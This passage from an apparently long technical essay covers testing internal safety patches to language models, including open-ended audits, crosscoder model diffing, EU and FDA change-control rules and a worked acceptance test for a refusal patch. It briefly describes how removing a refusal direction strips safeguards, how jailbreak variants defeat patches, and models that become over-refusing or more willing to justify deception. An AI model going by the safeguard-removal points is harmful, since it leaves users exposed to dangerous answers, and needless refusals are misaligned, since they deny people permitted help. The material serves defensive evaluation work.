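Pope and colleagues stress that the findings depend on the prompts. If they had used only Persona, the unlearned model would have looked undamaged. They also acknowledge that the method examines typical answers, so it may miss failures that are rare or appear only under attack.

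A short calculation shows how common a side effect has to be. Suppose it appears in a fraction $f$ of the changed model's answers and leaves the others as they were. Even a perfect judge could identify only the affected answers and would have to guess on the rest, so

$$\text{AUC} \le f + \frac{1-f}{2} = 0.5 + \frac{f}{2}$$

The weakest hypotheses accepted for the ROME edits had an AUC of about 0.58. An all-or-nothing side effect would therefore have to appear in roughly 15 percent of a group's answers before the audit could confirm it. If a patch made the model give dangerous advice once in a thousand answers, the audit would almost certainly miss it. A targeted test would find it far more easily, but someone would have to anticipate the problem to write one.

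The number of findings also depends on the judge. For the ROME edits, an average of 29 hypotheses per prompt collection passed with the team's main judge, a Qwen model, but only 14 passed with a Gemini model and 17 with GPT-5-nano. All three judges found the most differences after training on reasoning and the fewest after unlearning, so the broad ranking is more reliable than the number of findings. The answers were also limited to 112 tokens and a single turn, so the tests miss anything that develops over a conversation.

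The method costs about ten cents per hypothesis in language model fees, so all 200 hypotheses for the ROME edits would have cost about $20, plus the computing needed to produce the answers.

### Comparing the insides of two models

Model diffing compares two models' activations instead of their answers. One common tool is a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns a single set of components to describe both models' activations on the same text. Components that matter in only one model may reflect what changed. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) trained crosscoders on 100 million pairs of activations to compare models from different developers, such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. The researchers then used steering to check whether the relevant components affected behaviour.

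Earlier crosscoders struggle to find changes when training has altered only a narrow part of a model's behaviour, according to *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026). The paper's version gives priority to directions that differ between the original and retrained models. The researchers tested it on ten models of one to nine billion weights with known changes, including implanted false facts and emergent misalignment. It reliably found directions that caused the new behaviour. It did better than methods based on ordinary sparse autoencoders but only matched methods that use no autoencoder, so the added complexity may not be necessary.

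These models were all fine-tuned, so the results may not carry over to ROME edits or steering vectors. With steering, the developer already knows which direction was added, so comparing activations might mostly rediscover it. It is harder to find out which answers that direction changes. Model diffing also depends on the text researchers run through both models. If none of that text triggers the changed behaviour, the comparison will probably miss it, just as a set of test prompts would.

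## What validation a safety-relevant edit should pass

Every method of finding regressions misses some, so a company that wants to ship an internal patch has to decide how much testing is enough. The main disagreements are over whether a patched model counts as a new model, whether a small edit needs fewer tests, and whether a patch should ever be permanent.

### How much testing is enough

The most cautious policy is to treat any edited model as new and repeat the full safety evaluation. The best argument for this is that nobody can calculate in advance how widely an edit will affect the model. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) knew of no technique that could put an upper limit in advance on how much fine-tuning will change a model's behaviour, and they doubted that one would appear soon. They saw the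 same difficulty with most methods of knowledge editing and unlearning.

A full evaluation is slow, though, and it mostly repeats tests chosen before the patch existed, so a company could spend weeks on one without asking the model about a pipe shelf.

Scaling the tests to an edit's likely reach focuses them where damage is most probable, such as on other facts about an edited subject or harmless requests that resemble a dangerous one. That reach is hard to estimate. The number of changed weights is a bad guide, since a single KN edit changed less than 1 percent of LLaMA-1 and ruined it. Occasionally the way a patch is implemented guarantees that some inputs are unaffected. CounterSteer, for example, needs no new test for conversations without tool results. Few patches have such a guarantee. For the rest, a developer can run the original and edited models on a few thousand ordinary prompts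 and see how far the next-word probabilities move, but this measures the change in behaviour after the edit rather than predicting it from the edit's size.

Some developers might accept patches only until the next training run, because patches interfere with one another, suppressed behaviour can come back, and steering a model during training did less damage than steering it afterwards. But retraining causes regressions too, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o, so replacing a well-tested patch with a poorly tested retrained model could make the product worse. A company that builds on someone else's open model may also have no training run planned. Giving each patch an expiry date still seems worthwhile, because someone then has to retest the patch or remove it.

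Hewitt makes the best case for judging a patch by behaviour alone. He argues that if a network can respond to any intervention in a complicated way, a persuasive account of what a vector means is no reason to trust a patch, and developers should put their effort into strong evaluations. This seems right as a rule for accepting patches, but it is less helpful for choosing tests, because no evaluation covers every prompt. Developers can use the leakage formula to find prompts that look nothing like the target and that nobody would have thought to try. They can therefore use theory to add tests, but should use it to remove one only when the patched model provably does the same calculation as the old one, as with CounterSteer.

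### What existing rules ask

The functional-safety standards IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 require engineers who change safety-related software in factories or cars to analyse which other parts the change could affect and to test those parts again. This works when a program divides into parts, but an impact analysis of an edit at layer 10 of a transformer would have to list every later layer and nearly every kind of prompt.

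Rules for medical devices fit internal patches better, because they are written for AI that its maker will keep changing. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise a device together with a predetermined change control plan, and the maker can then make the planned changes without applying again. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), a plan describes the intended changes, explains how the maker will build and test each one, and assesses their benefits and risks. The FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025 with the same three components.

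Several recommendations in the FDA's 2024 text would suit language models well. The maker should set the pass marks in advance, keep the test data away from the people who develop the change, and test each change both separately and together with the others. If a change misses its pass mark, the maker should record the failure and not release the change. It may test again only if an investigation shows that something else caused the failure. The FDA also asks how the maker will check that improving one aspect of performance has not unacceptably worsened another. Its example is sensitivity and specificity, which closely resemble refusing dangerous requests and answering harmless ones.

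The developer should also compare each new version with both the previous version and the original. If the developer allows each patch to lower a test score by one point and compares each version only with the one before, ten patches can lower the score by ten points without any of them failing.

The guidance is not binding, although a maker that departs from an authorised plan may face legal action. Its main limitation for safety patches is that a plan must list specific changes beforehand, and most of the failures that patches target are unexpected. A plan might cover a type of patch, such as a refusal vector for a newly discovered kind of dangerous request. Permission to patch whatever goes wrong would probably be too vague, because the FDA wants a limited number of changes that the maker can test.

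The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. A change that the provider foresaw and assessed at the start is not a "substantial modification", so it does not require a new assessment. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, uses a hypothetical hospital to show how this can go wrong. One program estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and a second uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The first program's maker releases a planned update that makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The second program now receives scores from a range nobody validated it on, so its alarms may get worse even though it has not changed. An internal patch to a model could similarly harm products that other companies build on it.

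These duties are not yet in force. The EU postponed them to late 2027 or 2028 in a package that the Council gave final approval in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

General-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, come under different rules. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a provider's model as the same model throughout its life, however often the provider changes it, and address modifications by other companies separately. If the model is among the most advanced, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, the provider must assess and reduce that risk continuously, with more thorough measures at regular intervals and before key decisions. The guidelines do not specify whether releasing a patch is such a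 decision, or which tests a patch would need.

A company that modifies another provider's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission treats it as an indication of such a change if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The Commission's *General FAQ* repeats this threshold and explains that most modifications will fall below it.

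An internal patch would fall far below the threshold of one-third of the original training compute. The smallest models that normally count as general-purpose took about $10^{23}$ arithmetic operations to train, and a third of that is about $3.3\times10^{22}$. An ASTRA repair took 2.7 seconds on average, which is $2.7\times10^{15}$ operations on hardware that performs $10^{15}$ a second. The threshold is about 12 million times larger.

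Computing power is a reasonable proxy for how much a model has learned, but a poor one for how much an edit has changed its safety. Removing the refusal direction takes very little computation and can make a model answer almost any request. A company that relied only on the compute threshold would conclude that such an edit gave it no new duties. The Commission could in principle still treat the edit as significant, because it calls the threshold indicative, the guidelines are not binding, and the FAQ says assessment will be case by case.

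Even a test based on behaviour can let a patch through because of how it is implemented. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose judging modified models by how differently they behave, but they list steering among the techniques that do not directly modify the underlying model. A rank-one weight edit can be equivalent to steering, so this distinction would put two patches with the same effect in different categories.

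The Commission has had stronger powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model, restrict access to it and fine its provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). But the guidelines include no acceptance test for a patch, so a company has to write its own.

### A proposed acceptance standard

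The standard below combines lessons from the experiments on internal patches and the change-control rules above. No regulator has adopted it, and others might reasonably choose different items.

| What the developer does | Failure it catches |
|---|---|
| Writes down what should change, what should stay the same and the pass marks, before building the patch | A patch that counts as a success only because someone moved the target |
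| Tries the target failure in new wordings, languages and formats that played no part in tuning | Incomplete fixes |
| Asks harmless questions that share the failure's form or its alarming words | Wrongful refusals that exam scores miss |
| Compares the old and patched models item by item on unrelated questions | Losses that equal gains conceal |
| Has both models write whole answers, including in long conversations | Repetition and unfinished or incoherent text |
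| Tests other safety behaviours, with and without jailbreaks | Safeguards that the patch weakened elsewhere |
| Runs an open-ended audit | Changes nobody thought to look for |
| Repeats the tests after further edits, fine-tuning or compression | Patches that interfere, and old behaviour that returns |
| Keeps the old version, releases the patch gradually and monitors it | Failures too rare for any test beforehand |

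The written statement needs the most thought when a patch changes a fact. If the patch updates the name of a company's chief executive, the statement should list the answers that ought to change as a result, because otherwise an item-by-item comparison will flag them as regressions. For a refusal patch, the statement should describe harmless requests near the refusal boundary, such as a historian's question about a bombing.

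The variants in Canesse and colleagues' test set are a good starting point. Each dangerous request has ten paraphrases, two translations, three versions with altered punctuation, three with spelling or grammar mistakes and one with inverted capitalization. Two translations are too few for a product that supports 40 languages. The set also contains no long conversations in which a user works up to the request, so a developer should add some.

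For the item-by-item comparison, a developer has to choose a measure that notices narrow changes. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer to score broad capabilities and add up the differences, since they want to know whether the law should treat a model as new, and a few altered answers should not decide that. A patch can do its damage in a few answers, so comparing the answers themselves is the better choice here. They describe a measure for this called CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probability Agreement):

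$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

$c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often the two models would agree if each picked its answer at random according to its own probabilities. $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would agree. The formula can be misleading when used to check a patch. Suppose a model always gives the right option a probability of 70 percent and the three wrong ones 10 percent each. If the developer compares this model with an exact copy of itself, both terms equal 0.52 and the score is zero, the same as for two unrelated models. A simpler version of CAPA uses only each model's chosen answer and gives identical models a score of 1, so it is safer for checking a patch.

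The open-ended audit is best at producing leads. Pope and colleagues suggest using its confirmed hypotheses to decide which targeted tests to run next. For example, if the audit finds that a patched assistant has become more willing to justify deception, the developer should write a test for deception and run it on both the original and patched models.

Someone other than the patch's developer should decide whether it has passed. The EU's code of practice, which providers of general-purpose models can follow to demonstrate compliance, separates these roles by requiring providers to allocate responsibility for risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance (European Commission, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, 2026). For a patch, the product team could own the risk while a separate assurance team holds the test questions and signs off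 on the result.

### A worked test for a refusal patch

Suppose a company's assistant explains how to build a pipe bomb when a user asks for a list of parts, and the developer makes a conditional steering patch to fix this. The patch's written statement requires the assistant to refuse to give practical instructions for explosive devices in every language it supports. The statement also names plumbing, carpentry, history, news and school chemistry as subjects where the assistant's answers should stay the same.

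| Test | Sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests | 300 new requests, each with 19 variants | The assistant refuses all of them |
| Harmless neighbours | 1,000 separate questions | At most 12 new refusals |
| Ordinary use | 3,000 requests drawn at random from recent use | No new wrongful refusals |
| General knowledge | The 14,042 questions of MMLU | At most 70 more negative flips than between two runs of the old model |
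| Written answers | 1,000 of the ordinary requests | Readers prefer the patched model's answer at least 476 times, with a tie counting as half |
| Other safeguards | 1,000 jailbroken requests about other dangers | A net loss below 3 percent, with 95 percent confidence |
| Open-ended audit | 200 hypotheses | No follow-up test confirms a harmful change |

Every limit in the table is a judgement about how much damage is tolerable, and only the sample sizes are calculated from those limits. If each dangerous request and its variants count as one test, and none of 300 tests fails, we can estimate that fewer than about 1 percent of such requests have a working variant.

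The test should show that the patched model wrongly refuses fewer than 2 percent of the harmless neighbours. If the true rate were 2 percent, the developer would expect 20 new refusals in 1,000 questions and would see 12 or fewer less than 5 percent of the time. People should read all 1,000 replies, because classifiers such as WildGuard miss some refusals. At ten seconds a reply, this takes about three hours.

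Readers who compare the two models' written answers should not know which model wrote which. If they prefer the patched model's answer in 476 of 1,000 comparisons, that is enough to conclude that the underlying rate at which they prefer it is at least 45 percent. If the two models are equally good, the patched one will reach 476 about 94 percent of the time, so the test will seldom reject a harmless patch. With only 400 comparisons, the test would reject about a third of harmless patches.

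For the other safeguards, let $b$ be the number of requests that only the old model handled safely, $c$ the number that only the patched model handled safely, and $n$ the total. An approximate upper limit on the net loss is

$$\frac{b - c + 1.645\sqrt{b+c}}{n}$$

If the patch makes 35 answers unsafe and 25 others safe, the limit is 2.3 percent and the patch passes. Every patch that Goyal and Daumé tested lost at least five points and would have failed. Their patches reduced refusals, though, so a patch that adds refusals may do better.

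The developer should run all these tests on the exact version it will ship, including any compression and all other patches. If the patch fails, the developer can adjust it but needs new test questions for the next attempt.

Current steering methods are not good enough by these standards. Refusals of harmless prompts rose by at least three percentage points in all 16 combinations of method and small model that Canesse and colleagues tested, so all 16 would probably fail the 2 percent limit. If the company raised the limit to 5 percent, allowing up to 38 new refusals, only AdaSteer and AlphaSteer on Mistral might pass. But both left the model answering more than a fifth of the dangerous prompts.

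That result could mean the standard is too strict, but the two kinds of failure should have different consequences. A patch that stops most of the dangerous answers and breaks nothing else is better than no patch, so the company can release it but should keep the fault on its list of open problems until all 300 requests pass. A patch that weakens other safeguards is much harder to justify, because it replaces a known danger with others the company may not be watching for.

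A patch that passed every test could still make the model wrongly refuse almost one ordinary request in a thousand. The testers' 300 dangerous requests are also not a random sample of what attackers will write. If one new wording in a thousand still works, an attacker who tries a thousand independent wordings has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one answer. Because this is a steering patch, anyone who obtained the weights could also run the model without it.

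### Testing while the fault is still live

Excluding the audit, the worked test needs about 64,000 answers from the two models, most of them single letters on an exam. Reading the replies takes about 45 hours, mostly spent comparing written answers at two minutes each. Writing 300 good dangerous requests might take about another 45 hours. A small team could probably finish in a week, which is quick compared with a full safety evaluation but slow if the assistant is already giving users bomb instructions.

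Suppose the model gives 20 dangerous answers a day. Testing a patch for a week before release would allow 140 of them, whereas releasing an imperfect patch on the first day that blocks 80 percent would allow 28. If people also ask 2,000 harmless questions a day that resemble the dangerous ones, and the patch refuses a quarter of them, it would wrongly refuse 3,500 over the week. Most people would accept that if the dangerous answers were bomb instructions. But if the assistant advises on medicines, some of those refusals could reach people who urgently need an answer, and a careful company might decide to finish testing first.

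The company can often avoid the choice by first adding a filter or a new system prompt. OpenAI, for example, used a new system prompt before it withdrew the GPT-4o update. These measures are also imperfect and need their own tests, but the company can remove them within minutes.

If a patch is urgent, a reasonable compromise is to run a shorter test first and the full one later. A day is enough to try 200 harmless requests close to the patched subject and 200 jailbroken requests on other subjects. That would not detect a loss of two or three percentage points, but it would easily detect a fall of 25 points, like the worst side effects of steering. The emergency patch should switch off automatically after two weeks unless it has passed the full test.

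This shortcut suits steering on a model that the company runs itself, where switching off the patch restores the old model exactly. An edit to weights that the company publishes for download needs the full test first, because people will keep their copies and build on them, and the company can't withdraw a mistake.
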